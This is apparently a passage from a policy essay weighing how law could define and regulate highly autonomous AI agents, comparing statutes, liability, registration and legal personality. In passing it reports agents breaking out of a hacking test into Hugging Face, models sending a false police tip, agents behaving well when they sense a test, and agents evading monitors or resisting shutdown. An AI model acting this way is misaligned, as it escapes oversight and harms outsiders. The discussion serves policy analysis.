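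Singapore's voluntary Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, published in January 2026, is the most detailed official guidance for agents. It describes agents as systems that plan and act over several steps, and recommends that organisations assess each agent's risk before using it. The factors to consider include the agent's autonomy, its access to sensitive data and outside systems, whether it can make changes or only read information, and whether people can reverse its actions.

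Those factors would separate the research agent that reads medical journals from the purchasing agent that can empty a bank account, but most of the statutory definitions would not. The framework also recommends human approval at important points and monitoring after release. It doesn't have to say how much each factor counts, because nobody will be fined for misjudging one. A statute that imposed penalties would need clearer thresholds.

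### The wording compared

| Instrument | What it covers | What follows | Status in December 2026 | Use of the three features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (US states) | Programs that act "without review or action by an individual" | The contracts they make can bind their users | In force in nearly every state | None |
| UNCITRAL model law | Systems that can act without human review | Actions count as the user's own | Model text for countries to enact | None directly; has a rule for unexpected actions |
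| GDPR, Article 22 | Significant decisions "based solely on automated processing" | Restrictions, and usually a right to human review | In force | None |
| AI Act, high-risk rules | Listed uses and certain regulated products | Assessment, documentation, human oversight | Duties start on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 | Opacity and mutability, in the duties |
| AI Act, general-purpose models | Models that can do many tasks | Documentation; more duties for systemic risk | In force | None as a test; autonomy is one criterion for systemic risk |
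| AI AGENT Act (US) | Software that a user authorises to act on a large platform | Registration and duties of care | Senate bill | Goal specification, through the user's reasonable expectations; opacity, through records |
| AI Agent Accountability Act (US) | Operators and developers of agents that hack | Criminal and civil liability | Proposed by two senators | None |
| CLAIM Act (US) | Developers whose agents cause harm | Liability despite reasonable care | Draft | None |
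| AI LEAD Act (US) | Nearly all software that predicts, recommends, acts or decides | Product liability | Senate bill | Opacity, through inferred defects; "unexpected" behaviour counts as design |
| AB 316 (California) | Anyone who develops, modifies or uses AI | No defence that the AI acted autonomously | In force | None |
| AI Basic Act (South Korea) | AI in listed high-impact areas | Risk management and oversight | In force | Adaptability, in the definition of AI |
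| Agentic AI framework (Singapore) | Systems that plan and act over several steps | Recommended limits, approvals and monitoring | Voluntary | Mutability, through monitoring |

No instrument in the table applies only to systems that are opaque, changeable and hard to instruct. Where these features appear, they mostly affect a duty or a rule of proof. They are easier to write into a duty than into a definition, because a duty can vary by degree. A judge can ask whether an operator understood an output well enough to use it safely, but a definition based on opacity would have to state exactly how hard a system must be to explain.

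Definitions based on what a system is, such as those in the AI Act and the AI LEAD Act, cover almost all AI and sometimes ordinary software. The EU and South Korea narrow the scope of their rules by listing uses. An inspector can check a use more easily than an internal property of a model, but lawmakers have to anticipate the dangerous uses, and a general-purpose agent can switch from an unlisted use to a listed one, such as screening job applications, within hours.

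AB 316 and the CLAIM Act depend less on the definition because they mainly set out who is responsible for harm. The Hawley–Murphy bill does the same for hacking. This approach works well for new designs, but it usually applies after someone has been hurt, and it gives regulators no list of systems to inspect beforehand.

Only the laws on contracts and automated decisions make the absence of human review the central test. A rough test is acceptable there because the consequences are mild. A contract stands, or a rejected applicant can ask for a person to review the decision. If the same test decided whether a company needed a licence, the company would have a strong incentive to hire someone to click "approve", and the statute would have to define how much attention counts as review.

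## Do highly autonomous systems need a category of their own?

Lawmakers need a reason to single out systems that nobody reviews before they define how much attention counts as human review. A separate category makes sense if the systems in it share a problem that existing rules miss, and if the same duties would address that problem in all of them. Opacity, change after deployment and incomplete goals are a weak basis for a category, because they call for different duties and occur in many systems that can do little damage. A stronger case exists for applying a few duties to any agent that can do serious damage without approval.

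### Do the three features belong together?

The three features often occur together in agents built on large language models. The model is too large for anyone to trace how it produces an output, the agent's memory keeps changing, and people instruct it in ordinary language, which leaves gaps in the goal. But each feature also occurs without the others. Many AI medical devices are opaque, even though they use a fixed algorithm for one clearly stated task. The hospital's old stock program changes whenever someone edits a rule, but anyone who can read code can see what the new rule does.

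A simple program can also have a poorly specified goal. The Law Commission describes an American program that used patients' past healthcare spending as a stand-in for medical need to identify those who might need extra care. Black and white patients whose care had cost the same did not necessarily have the same needs, so the program rated proportionately fewer very sick Black patients as high-need. The program was neither autonomous nor adaptive, and people knew what it measured, so they could find the fault and correct it.

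The features also call for different duties, which fall on different companies:

| Feature | Duty that would help | Who could carry it out |
|---|---|---|
| Opacity | Keep logs and saved copies, so that an expert can rerun a decision | Integrator |
| Mutability | Report and retest changes, and monitor the agent in use | Whoever makes the change |
| Incomplete goals | Limit what the agent may do, and test whether it cheats | Operator for the limits, developer for the tests |

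The best argument for treating the features together is that each makes the others harder to deal with. An inspector who can read a program can see what changed and retest only that part. If a model is opaque but never changes, one long trial remains good evidence. The purchasing agent is both opaque and changeable, so neither method works. If its goal is also incomplete, it may pass a retest without doing what the hospital wants.

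That is a good reason to make some duties stricter when a system has several of the features, for example by requiring a full retest instead of a partial one. A regulator could do this without creating a new legal class. Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Untangling AI Liability*, likewise want courts to treat different AI harms differently, even though the harms may seem at first to be one subject.

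### Leaving it to general law

The Trump administration wants to rely mainly on liability. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that the best guarantee of safety is that "creators are liable for what they build and generate", Stanciuc reports. Bessent also refused to give AI companies a "liability shield" and held OpenAI's management responsible for the break-in at Hugging Face, according to Pringle's *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (2026). The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence Legislative Recommendations* (2026) advises Congress not to create a new federal body to write AI rules.

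Courts have dealt with new technology before. *Addressing AI-Related Harms Through Existing Tort Doctrines* (Lior, 2024) argues that tort doctrines are flexible enough to handle AI despite its opacity. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce reached a similar view of English law.

Hyperdimensional's *A Legal Framework for AI Agents*, a 2024 newsletter article, proposes building on the law of agency. It argues that nobody can foresee every dispute AI agents will cause, but judges have spent centuries deciding who is liable when a person acting for someone else causes harm. It would treat an AI agent as a tool and hold the user responsible for what the agent does, unless the agent wildly exceeds its job, as set out in the user agreement, the developer's standing instructions and the user's request. For example, a user who asked for a plane ticket would not automatically be responsible if the agent kidnapped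 an airline executive's son to get one.

This would settle some cases easily. Ordering the wrong drug is within a purchasing agent's job, so the hospital would answer for it. Stealing another hospital's password is probably outside that job, so the developer might answer for it instead. But Bessent wants creators to pay, while Hyperdimensional looks to users first, so people who agree that general law is enough can still disagree about whom to sue. Courts would have to resolve that disagreement case by case.

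Hyperdimensional also rejects opacity as a reason for special treatment. Few people can explain how their computer works, and a driver who misuses cruise control is still responsible for the crash. This is a good argument against excusing users but a weaker one about safety, because an engineer can explain cruise control even if the driver can't, whereas nobody can fully explain the purchasing agent.

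A more serious objection is that liability can discourage companies from looking for danger. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, calls tort liability "actively perverse" in some respects and notes that society relies heavily on AI developers to discover the risks. Reed and colleagues describe a similar problem in regulation. Close monitoring of an AI system produces evidence that the company knew about a fault, so a company that hardly looks can more plausibly plead ignorance.

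Courts could reduce the problem by changing what a victim has to prove. Ramakrishnan suggests a "malfunction doctrine" for negligence, modelled on one in product liability, and a wider duty of care that would cover some financial and emotional injuries. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, argues that a developer should not escape liability merely because the harm occurred in a novel or obscure way. Both ideas would make ignorance a weaker defence, but a court would still act only after someone has been hurt and has sued.

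California's lawsuit against OpenAI is already a large test of general law. The state sued on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face break-in and other alleged attacks, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026). It alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about safety. If California wins, the case for relying on general law will be stronger, at least against large, identifiable companies.

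Liability and regulation are also compatible. Marcus (2026), in *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy*, supports holding AI companies liable but objects to treating this as an argument against regulation. The administration has gone a little further than lawsuits. In October, after Anthropic disclosed that its models had sent a false tip to the police during testing, the White House's Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to repair any harm and to report incidents, which liability alone would not have required.

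### Harm that nobody can pay for

Liability makes a company careful only to the extent that it has something to lose. Kovac (2021), in *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Uncontemplated Hazards*, warns that AI could cause harm beyond what any responsible company can pay. Economists call such a defendant "judgment-proof". Kovac cites a model by Steven Shavell, an economist, in which a company has assets y and could cause a larger harm h. It chooses how much to spend on care, x, to minimise

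x + p(x)y,

where p(x) is the chance of an accident. The company uses y rather than h because it can't lose more than it has.

Suppose a developer has £100 million, its agent could cause £10 billion of damage, and spending £x on care leaves an accident risk of 10,000/x. If the developer would have to pay £y after an accident, its expected costs are lowest when x = 100√y. It can pay at most £100 million, so it spends £1 million on care and leaves a 1% risk. If it had to pay for all the damage, it would spend £10 million and cut the risk to 0.1%. The developer's limited assets therefore make an accident ten times as likely, and if one happens, the victims recover at most a hundredth of their losses.

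Compulsory insurance would help victims, and insurers could charge careless developers more. But Kovac notes that insurance may make companies less careful if insurers can't monitor them well, and an opaque agent that changes every day is hard to monitor. An insurer may also refuse to cover a £10 billion loss. Blycha and colleagues add that if people have no practical way to manage or insure the risk, strict liability could deter them from using agents at all.

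Kovac therefore favours safety rules that apply before any harm occurs. The argument is convincing for systems that could cause a disaster, but it has little to do with the purchasing agent's choice of gloves, because a hospital can pay for bad gloves. The size of the possible harm makes a defendant judgment-proof, and none of the three features measures that size.

### Leaving it to sector regulators

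If some rules must be in place before harm occurs, the regulators who already supervise banks, hospitals and websites could write them. Reed and colleagues examined whether this would work in three areas of regulation, in research that Microsoft helped to fund. They concluded that the basic tools still suit autonomous AI but that regulators need to use them differently.

Data protection law handles highly autonomous systems fairly well. Under the GDPR, an organisation that decides how to process personal data is responsible for the result, and choosing to use an autonomous system is part of that decision. The Dutch tax authority's automated scoring marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected fraudsters. The authority argued that no human had personally decided to discriminate, but the Dutch data protection regulator rejected that argument.

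British financial regulation also sets outcomes that firms must achieve, and holds some senior managers personally responsible for them. But according to Reed and colleagues, regulators find it hard to justify severe penalties for isolated failures at a firm that followed their guidance, so in practice the standard is closer to due diligence.

Online content rules are the least suited to highly autonomous systems because they were designed for posts written by people. The EU's Digital Services Act covers information that one user provides and another requests. Some scholars argue that when a user asks a platform's own AI to write a post, the user and the platform provide it jointly, which would put the post outside the Act. Britain's Online Safety Act has a similar gap. Ofcom, the regulator, could investigate whether X had reduced the risk of people seeing illegal AI-generated images on its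 platform, but not how the standalone Grok service created such images.

Reed and colleagues trace these difficulties to three assumptions: that a regulated firm can know and control its own risks, that people make its decisions, and that it can explain its failures. They propose a change for each.

To deal with missing knowledge, regulators would extend their oversight further up the supply chain. British financial firms that outsource important IT work must already make their suppliers disclose problems and give the regulator access. The Treasury can also put a supplier under direct oversight if its failure could threaten the financial system. A hospital regulator could require hospitals to buy agents only from integrators that disclose known faults. This would probably have helped in the naloxone case if the integrator knew that its agent sometimes condensed notes badly.

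Reed and colleagues suggest that an AI's decisions should be at least as good as those a human would make in the same situation. This standard is easy to apply to the naloxone order, because a pharmacist could testify that a competent buyer would not have confused the two drugs. They accept exceptions. For example, a diagnostic system slightly worse than a specialist might be acceptable if specialists are scarce and it gives patients an answer much sooner.

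A human standard works less well when many systems make the same choice. Reed and colleagues warn that agents trained on similar data may adopt the same strategy without any collusion, which could move financial markets very quickly. Suppose 200 hospitals use the same purchasing agent and all drop the same glove supplier one morning. Each decision might be one a sensible buyer would make, but together they could bankrupt that supplier and leave other suppliers short of stock.

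Their third proposal, real-time oversight, addresses this better. Regulators would monitor how systems behave in use instead of mainly reviewing firms' reports afterwards, and would probably need AI to do so. A 2026 review for Britain's Financial Conduct Authority recommended something similar. Monitoring behaviour doesn't require anyone to explain the model, although an agent may learn to evade the monitor.

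The main objection to relying on sector regulation is that it overlaps in some places and leaves gaps in others. An EU bank that uses AI to score borrowers must already satisfy data protection law, the AI Act, equality law, and rules on investment services and consumer credit. Reed and colleagues say that these rules require the bank to answer incompatible questions about the same system. Four British regulators have set up a forum to coordinate their work, which can reduce overlaps but can't give a regulator powers that Parliament hasn't granted. The attack on Hugging Face shows a gap between sectors, because the agents responsible were taking a hacking test inside an AI company, and no bank, hospital or website regulator oversaw that test.

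### Systems too dangerous to test

The argument for a distinct class is strongest for systems that might be dangerous even during development. *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) focuses on "long-term planning agents", which choose plans according to how well they serve a goal over a long period. Such an agent has an incentive to deceive people and resist their control, because switching it off would stop it from reaching its goal. This incentive can arise even if people chose a goal that sounds harmless.

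*Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), a summary from CHAI, a research centre at Berkeley, explains why tests may not reveal whether an agent would escape human control. The tester has to give the agent an opportunity to escape. A capable agent may notice if the opportunity is fake and behave well, while a real opportunity could lead to the disaster the test was meant to prevent. Cohen and colleagues therefore propose barring developers from building "sufficiently capable" agents of this kind, making reporting mandatory, and strictly controlling the resources needed to build them.

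Events since 2024 have strengthened the argument about testing. Leading models now often mention that they may be in a test, and at least one cheated much less when a researcher told it that it was being tested. At Hugging Face, agents in a test that was meant to be isolated had a real opportunity to act outside it, and they took it. The incident shows that a test can cause harm outside the laboratory, but not that the agents had long-term plans of their own, since they were apparently trying to learn how the test would score them.

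This class passes the test for a category better than the three features do. Its members share a problem that approval by testing misses, and one remedy, not building them, would deal with it in every case. It is hard to decide what "sufficiently capable" means, because the ban might cover agents that companies already sell if the threshold is low, or take effect too late if it is high.

A ban would also give up whatever good these systems could do. *Keep The Future Human*, an essay by Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, argues, however, that people can get nearly everything they want from less dangerous designs. Aguirre thinks systems that combine high autonomy, high generality (the ability to do many kinds of task) and high intelligence should wait until someone can guarantee that they are secure. Systems that lack at least one of these traits are "Tool AI", which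 Aguirre considers probably manageable.

Aguirre's test correctly excludes the spam filter, which has all three of the other features but is neither general nor very intelligent. The purchasing agent is harder to classify. It does one job, but the model inside it may be able to write software and break into computers. If the integrator limits the agent to the supplier catalogue and a capped payment account, it is much closer to a tool, although the model hasn't changed. A definition would therefore need to be based on the whole system.

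Aguirre would also cap the computing power that developers may use, and make them strictly liable for highly autonomous, general and capable systems. *Position* (2025) proposes regulating agents based on the sequences of actions they carry out autonomously, instead of computing power. That fits the purchasing agent better, because a model trained with little computing power can still do a lot of harm with a bank account. But computing power is more useful to a regulator who wants to intervene before a model exists, since nobody can observe its actions yet.

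### Registration

Most agents are far below Aguirre's threshold, but they still raise the same problem when they deal with strangers. Suppose a supplier receives an order for a million gloves from software it has never dealt with. Existing technical protocols can show that the agent exists and has permission to use a system. Blycha and colleagues say these protocols can't show who is legally responsible for the agent or whether anyone gave it valid authority to buy, and call this the "legal attribution gap".

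They propose a register that ties every agent to at least one identified person or company. Each agent would also carry machine-readable legal terms, which software would check before the agent acted. The purchasing agent's terms might allow it to spend £5,000 a month on medical supplies, so a supplier's system would reject a £50,000 order. If something went wrong, the responsible person could revoke the agent's authority.

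A simpler version would give agents only an identity number. Tech Policy Press' *AI Agents: Why We Should Strategize on Governance* supports a proposal by Alan Chan, Noam Kolt and colleagues to issue such IDs before deployment, and would take this step before deciding on liability rules. That order seems sensible, because victims can't benefit from a liability rule if they can't find the defendant.

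The obvious objection is that criminals won't register their agents, and that an agent able to copy itself could produce unregistered copies. Blycha and colleagues acknowledge the danger of unregistered agents that replicate. Letting companies refuse to deal with unregistered agents would partly address this, because those agents would struggle to buy or sell anything. It wouldn't stop an agent that breaks into a system instead of asking for access.

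A register would also do little about bad decisions. The naloxone patient already knew which hospital to sue, and a registered agent can misread its notes as easily as an unregistered one. But registration costs much less than a licence, and the same duty makes sense for a very wide range of agents. It doesn't require a regulator to measure opacity or decide whether a goal is complete. Registration would be excessive for a spam filter, so the duty should probably start when an agent can spend money, sign contracts or change other people's systems.

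### Adjustable thresholds

Any such starting point may become outdated. Engin and Hand propose that regulators measure systems continuously on three dimensions and adjust the thresholds as evidence accumulates. The dimensions are decision authority (who really makes the decision), process autonomy (how independently the system works) and accountability configuration (how responsibility is divided among the people and systems involved).

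They compare this to lending. A bank keeps scoring borrowers on the same credit scale but raises or lowers the score it requires when the economy changes. An AI regulator could similarly demand closer supervision when an agent crosses a threshold, for example when it produces so many outputs that people can check only a sample.

The approach is good for detecting changes that nobody announced. Engin and Hand suggest that hospitals track how often clinicians override an AI's advice. If the purchasing manager rejected 10% of the agent's proposed orders in January and 0.1% in June, the agent may now be making the decisions in practice, even though its formal authority hasn't changed. But the rate may have fallen either because the agent improved or because the manager stopped reading the orders. The hospital could find out which by adding a few deliberately wrong orders to the queue.

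Companies may object that they can't plan if the thresholds keep changing. Engin and Hand answer that companies could be certain of the current thresholds and the process for changing them, though not of staying in the same category. Engin and Hand also warn against adjusting the thresholds too often, which would make the rules respond to noise.

That answer works for duties that a company can increase gradually, such as how many orders to check. It works less well for licences and criminal penalties, where people need to know in advance whether they are breaking the law. The comparison with lending is also imperfect, because a bank that sets its cut-off badly usually loses its own money, while a regulator that makes the same mistake harms others. The regulator would therefore need more checks on its power.

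Engin and Hand admit that no validated measures of the three dimensions exist yet, and reply that economists also had to construct measures such as inflation. But inflation figures took a long time to develop, and lawmakers have to decide about agents now. Engin and Hand would keep fixed categories, such as the AI Act's risk levels, as a baseline and use the measurements within them. Their proposal is therefore more a way to maintain a category than an alternative to having one.

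### Legal personality

The most radical option is to make some AI systems legal persons, so that a victim could sue the system itself. Legal personality is a bundle of rights and duties that the law can give to almost anything. Companies have it, and the Law Commission notes that some temples in India and a river in New Zealand have a form of it. The European Parliament raised the possibility of giving it to robots in 2017, but a group of experts called the idea ethically and legally inappropriate, and it went no further.

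The Law Commission lists three arguments for giving AI systems legal personality but makes no recommendation. Legal personality could fill gaps where no human or company is responsible. It could encourage innovation by relieving developers of some of the liability. It might even encourage AI systems to behave safely, because they would have something to lose.

The last argument is speculative, because there is little reason to assume an AI system would care about its bank balance unless training had made it care. The second argument is also the main argument against the idea, because separating developers from liability gives them less reason to be careful.

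Suppose the purchasing agent were a legal person with £50,000 in its account, and the naloxone patient needed £10 million for lifelong care. If the agent alone were liable, he would receive 0.5% of what he needed. Under existing law, he has a chance of recovering the full amount from the hospital or the integrator. Legal personality would make the judgment-proof problem worse by creating a defendant with almost no assets.

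Supporters could reply that the law should require each AI person to hold enough money or insurance. The Law Commission suggests that such systems might also need to be registered and have identifiable owners, as companies do. But if a human or company has to pay the premium and be named on the register, a legislature could impose both duties on the integrator and keep treating the agent as a tool. Kovac also prefers to keep AI within existing legal categories.

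Giving AI systems legal personality would leave other questions open. The Law Commission points out that a court would still have to decide how careful an AI should be when it is better than people at some tasks and worse at others. Lawmakers would also have to decide which systems qualify. Writers have suggested autonomy, awareness and intentionality as criteria, but only autonomy is reasonably easy to observe. The Law Commission doubts that any present system is advanced enough to qualify.

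Some people worry that a special category, even one without legal personality, will encourage organisations to blame the machine. Refusing to create one would not remove that temptation, since the Dutch tax authority tried something close to that without a category. The wording of the duties matters more. If the rule is that "the agent must act carefully", a hospital can easily offer the excuse that the agent failed. It has much less room to do so if the rule requires the hospital to name a manager who can stop the agent and to answer for what it buys.

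## Can the category be drawn precisely enough to regulate?

A duty to answer for an AI agent works only if the hospital, the integrator and the regulator can all tell whether the duty applies. People who apply the definition to the same system must therefore reach roughly the same answer. Definitions based on the three proposed features (opacity, change after deployment and goal specification) mostly fail this test. A definition based on what a system may do without approval comes much closer to passing.

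### What a good legal definition has to do

Schuett (2019), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, derives six requirements for legal definitions from European and American law.

| Requirement | What it means | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Not over-inclusive | It leaves out cases the rule has no reason to cover | Proportionality |
| Not under-inclusive | It covers the cases the rule is meant for | Effectiveness |
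| Precise | People can tell clearly whether a case falls under it | Legal certainty in the EU, the vagueness doctrine in the US |
| Understandable | People without expert knowledge can, in principle, apply it | The same two principles |
| Practicable | People can apply it with little effort, using information they normally have | Good legislative practice |
| Flexible | It keeps working as the technology changes | Good legislative practice |

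Under the vagueness doctrine, an American court can strike down a law if ordinary people have to guess what it means. A court can't strike down a law for ignoring the last two requirements, but such a law will be expensive to apply and soon out of date. The requirements also conflict with each other. For example, a precise threshold such as "more than £5,000 a month" needs regular updating. Replacing it with "substantial sums" may avoid that for decades, but a hospital would be unsure what amount counts.

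Schuett concluded that existing definitions of AI were far too broad and vague, and a later survey supports this. *Defining Artificial Intelligence* (Weitzel, 2025) collected 100 definitions from 62 jurisdictions and international bodies. A quarter of the jurisdictions used wording that would cover a cheap calculator, and another third had no definition.

Schuett recommends dropping the term "AI" and combining narrower elements, namely how a system is made, what people use it for, and what it can do. One element is rarely enough. For example, an industrial robot and a vending machine can both move physical objects, but they don't need the same safety rules. Combining elements narrows the definition. The proposed category does combine them, so it at least has the form Schuett recommends.

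One objection is that courts apply imprecise words such as "reasonable" every day. Schuett replies that vagueness is a matter of degree, and that leaving a definition to the courts only changes who has to solve the problem.

### Why American statutes now need more precise wording

For 40 years, American federal agencies could clarify vague statutes themselves. Under a rule named after the 1984 *Chevron* case, courts had to accept an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute, even if they would have read it differently. The case concerned the phrase "stationary source" in the Clean Air Act. The Environmental Protection Agency let states treat all the polluting equipment in a plant as one source, and the Supreme Court deferred to the agency.

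The Supreme Court's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* ended *Chevron* deference in June 2024. The Congressional Research Service's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations* (2024) explains that *Chevron* conflicted with the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how courts review agencies. Courts must now decide for themselves what a statute means. They may find an agency's view persuasive, especially if the agency has held it consistently since the statute was new, but they don't have to accept it.

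*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* gives an example of how courts' review of agency definitions has changed. Congress had told the Department of Energy to set efficiency standards for "small electric motors", and in 2010 the department decided that the term covered motors of up to 3 horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that anything above 1 horsepower wasn't small. The court upheld the department's reading because it found the statute ambiguous and the reading reasonable. Today a court would probably compare the two readings and choose the better one.

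If Congress regulated "highly autonomous" systems without defining the phrase, an agency might decide that it meant systems that take more than 20 actions without approval. A company whose agent takes 25 could challenge that reading in court, and the court would have little basis for a decision. The Institute for Law & AI notes that courts in many countries rely on a term's ordinary meaning, but even "agent" has no settled meaning. Lassiter and Bent quote OpenAI's definition, which is about completing tasks independently for a user, and Anthropic's, which is about language models that direct their own processes and use of tools.

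An older federal definition, in the defence authorisation act for 2019, would not help much. It covers systems that work in unpredictable circumstances "without significant human oversight". According to Adams, Bogen and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Technologies of our Time*, the definition helped the Department of Defense to coordinate its work and justify its budget. The vagueness of "significant" matters little for those purposes, but it would be a problem in a law that imposes fines.

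Congress could write a general definition of "highly autonomous" and tell a named agency to set the numbers. In its opinion, the Supreme Court accepts that Congress may expressly give an agency the power to define a term, and cites statutes that do so. Adams and colleagues overstate the ruling's effect when they write that lawmakers "can no longer confer this responsibility to executive agencies".

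However, the power has to cover more than adjusting a computing threshold, or the agency might be unable to switch to another measure when computing power stops being informative. A very broad power might not satisfy courts, which want clear authorisation from Congress before an agency decides a question of great economic or political significance. LawAI, the Institute for Law & AI, thinks that defining "frontier AI" could be such a question. These limits apply to US federal agencies, and other countries have their own rules.

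### Can anyone assess the three features?

Whether a system is opaque depends on who examines it and with what tools. A purchasing manager may be unable to explain an agent's order that an expert with the agent's saved notes could explain in an afternoon. A statute would therefore have to specify an observer, such as an independent examiner with full access and the methods in general use. Even then, a new inspection method could take a system out of the category without making it any less dangerous.

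The examiner would also need a way to show that nobody can explain the system. One option is to study the purchasing agent for a week, then predict what it will do with 200 altered orders. The agent counts as opaque if fewer than 90% of the predictions are right. Two examiners could compare their scores. But an agent that buys the cheapest approved product 95% of the time would easily avoid being classed as opaque, even if nobody could explain the other 5% of its orders, which might be the ones that hurt someone.

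A definition based on mutability needs a threshold for material change, because almost all software changes after release. Weitzel also wants lawmakers to specify whether "learning" means learning before release or only afterwards, which most definitions leave unclear. Inspectors can check a system's capacity to change before release, but a threshold based on that capacity would include nearly every program that receives updates. A threshold based on actual change would cover a system only after its behaviour has shifted.

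Measuring actual change is also difficult. Suppose the integrator reruns 1,000 old orders each month and reports a material change if the agent picks a different supplier in more than 5% of them. If the agent's choices already differ in an average of 4% of orders from one run to the next, chance alone will sometimes push it over the limit. But a new note that makes the agent confuse naloxone with naltrexone might change only one order in 1,000, far below the limit. The threshold would have to depend on how serious a change is as well as how common it is.

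How hard a goal is to specify depends on the task as much as on the system. "Buy 1,000 nitrile gloves from Supplier B for £36" is nearly a complete instruction, but "keep the wards supplied" is not. The same agent can receive both on the same morning, so on a literal reading it would move in and out of the category as its instructions changed. An assessor who examined the agent before release wouldn't know which instructions a hospital would give it.

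Lawmakers also have to be careful about whose goals a definition mentions. Weitzel warns that a definition limited to "human-defined objectives" would exclude a system that had started to pursue its own aims, the kind regulators would most want to cover. Weitzel makes the same criticism of the AI Act's "explicit or implicit objectives", but it is less convincing there because the European Commission's guidelines let an assessor deduce implicit objectives from the system's behaviour.

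| Feature | Who could assess it | Evidence | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opacity | Independent examiner | Predictions about altered cases | Before release, and again when methods improve |
| Mutability | Integrator, with an auditor | Design documents for the capacity; reruns of old cases for actual change | Before release for the capacity; only afterwards for actual change |
| Difficulty of specification | Operator, or experts in the task | Instructions, and whether results that comply with them are acceptable | Whenever the task changes |

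No single inspection, and no single assessor, could settle all three.

### A draft definition

A definition that follows the proposal also needs a test of independence, or it will include the spam filter. "Autonomy" alone is too weak. Weitzel gives the example of a user who tells a computer to show a picture of a dog. The computer sets about two million pixels without asking about any of them, so it has some autonomy in the ordinary sense. The draft therefore counts only actions that matter:

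> An AI system is highly autonomous if it can carry out a series of consequential actions without a person approving each one, and if (a) an independent examiner with full access and methods in general use cannot reliably find out why it acts as it does; (b) its weights, memory, instructions or tools can change after release in ways that materially alter what it does; and (c) the people who instruct it cannot state its task completely enough that following the statement would give the result they want. An action is consequential if it spends more than a set sum, makes a contract, changes records or software that people rely on, or could injure someone.

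Paragraph (b) leaves out changes in a system's surroundings. These changes can alter what the system does, but they happen to every system, so including them would make the paragraph useless for telling systems apart.

### Eight cases

The results depend on assumptions about each system. The image classifier only labels photographs. The trading program buys and sells shares all day, and each night it updates a short pricing formula that any analyst can read. The chatbot's developer replaces its model from time to time. The last agent has the same model and memory as the coding agent, but a person properly checks each action.

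| System | Consequential actions without approval | Opaque | Can change materially | Hard to specify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No | No | No | No |
| Fixed image classifier | No | Yes | No | No |
| Recommender that keeps learning | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Trading program | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Robotaxi with frozen software | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Chatbot without tools | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
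| Coding agent with memory | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent needing approval for each action | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Several entries are debatable. The classifier gets a "no" for specification because "give the label that a careful person would give" is a clear goal, even though nobody can write down exactly what a cat looks like. The robotaxi gets a "yes" because a good driver sometimes has to break a rule, such as to let an ambulance through. Someone who thinks traffic law describes good driving well enough would disagree. The recommender doesn't spend money or change records, but it may affect what millions of people believe, and a lawmaker who cared about that would call its actions consequential.

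The draft requires all three features. A legislature could instead require any two or any one:

| Features required | Covered by the draft | Also covered if the approval test is removed |
|---|---|---|
| All three | Coding agent | Recommender, chatbot, agent needing approval |
| Any two | Coding agent, robotaxi | Recommender, chatbot, agent needing approval |
| Any one | Coding agent, robotaxi, trading program | Recommender, chatbot, agent needing approval, image classifier |

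The approval test largely determines which systems the category covers. Without it, even the strictest version covers a chatbot that can only write text, and the loosest covers everything except the thermostat. Once the test is applied, requiring any of the three features can only remove systems from the category. Requiring at least one feature changes nothing in these cases, because every system that passes the test already has one.

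The systems that the features exclude aren't obviously safer. If the trading program stopped updating its formula, it would have none of the features and would fall outside even the loosest version of the category, but it could lose just as much money. In 2012 Knight Capital, an American trading firm, lost more than $400 million in about 45 minutes because of faulty software that was not opaque and did not learn. Excluding trading programs and robotaxis may be harmless where financial and road regulators already supervise them. Excluding a purchasing agent whose integrator had frozen its memory would be harder to defend, since no specialist regulator would supervise it.

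### How errors combine

Suppose an assessor judges each feature correctly 90% of the time, and an error about one feature makes an error about another neither more nor less likely. The chance of judging all three correctly is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729,

or about 73%. If the assessor also has to judge the approval test, with the same accuracy, the figure falls to about 66%.

An error doesn't always put a system in the wrong class. If a statute requires any two features and the system has all three, one mistake makes no difference. The following table shows how often the assessor would find that a system had enough features, assuming it passes the approval test:

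| Features the system really has | All three required | Any two required | Any one required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 72.9% | 97.2% | 99.9% |
| Two | 8.1% | 82.8% | 99.1% |
| One | 0.9% | 17.2% | 91.9% |
| None | 0.1% | 2.8% | 27.1% |

If the statute requires all three features, the assessor misses 27% of the systems that belong in the category. If it requires only one, the assessor wrongly includes 27% of the systems that have none. Requiring two avoids both extremes but often misclassifies systems with one or two features.

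The problem is worse when few agents qualify. Suppose a statute requires all three features, and a regulator assesses 1,000 agents, of which 50 have all three and 950 have two. The regulator would correctly include about 36 agents and wrongly include about 77, so about two-thirds of the agents in the category wouldn't meet the definition.

The errors probably wouldn't be independent, because a system that is hard to inspect makes all three judgements harder. An assessor who is right about each feature 90% of the time would get all three right 90% of the time if the errors always occurred together, and 70% of the time if they never coincided. With independent errors, the assessor would need to be right about each feature 96.5% of the time to get all three right 90% of the time. The 90% accuracy assumed for each feature is only an illustration, since nobody has measured how accurately people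 judge these features.

Lenders have faced a similar problem in defining "good" and "bad" customers. According to research that Engin and Hand describe, the ideal definition may be hard to predict accurately, and a slightly different one may give better results because the lender can apply it more reliably. A legislature could likewise test whether the system accepts open-ended instructions in ordinary language, rather than whether a task is hard to specify. This test is cruder, but an inspector could apply it from the product's interface and would rarely be wrong. If inspectors judged each of three such elements correctly 99% of the time, they would get all three right about 97% of the time.

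### Evasion

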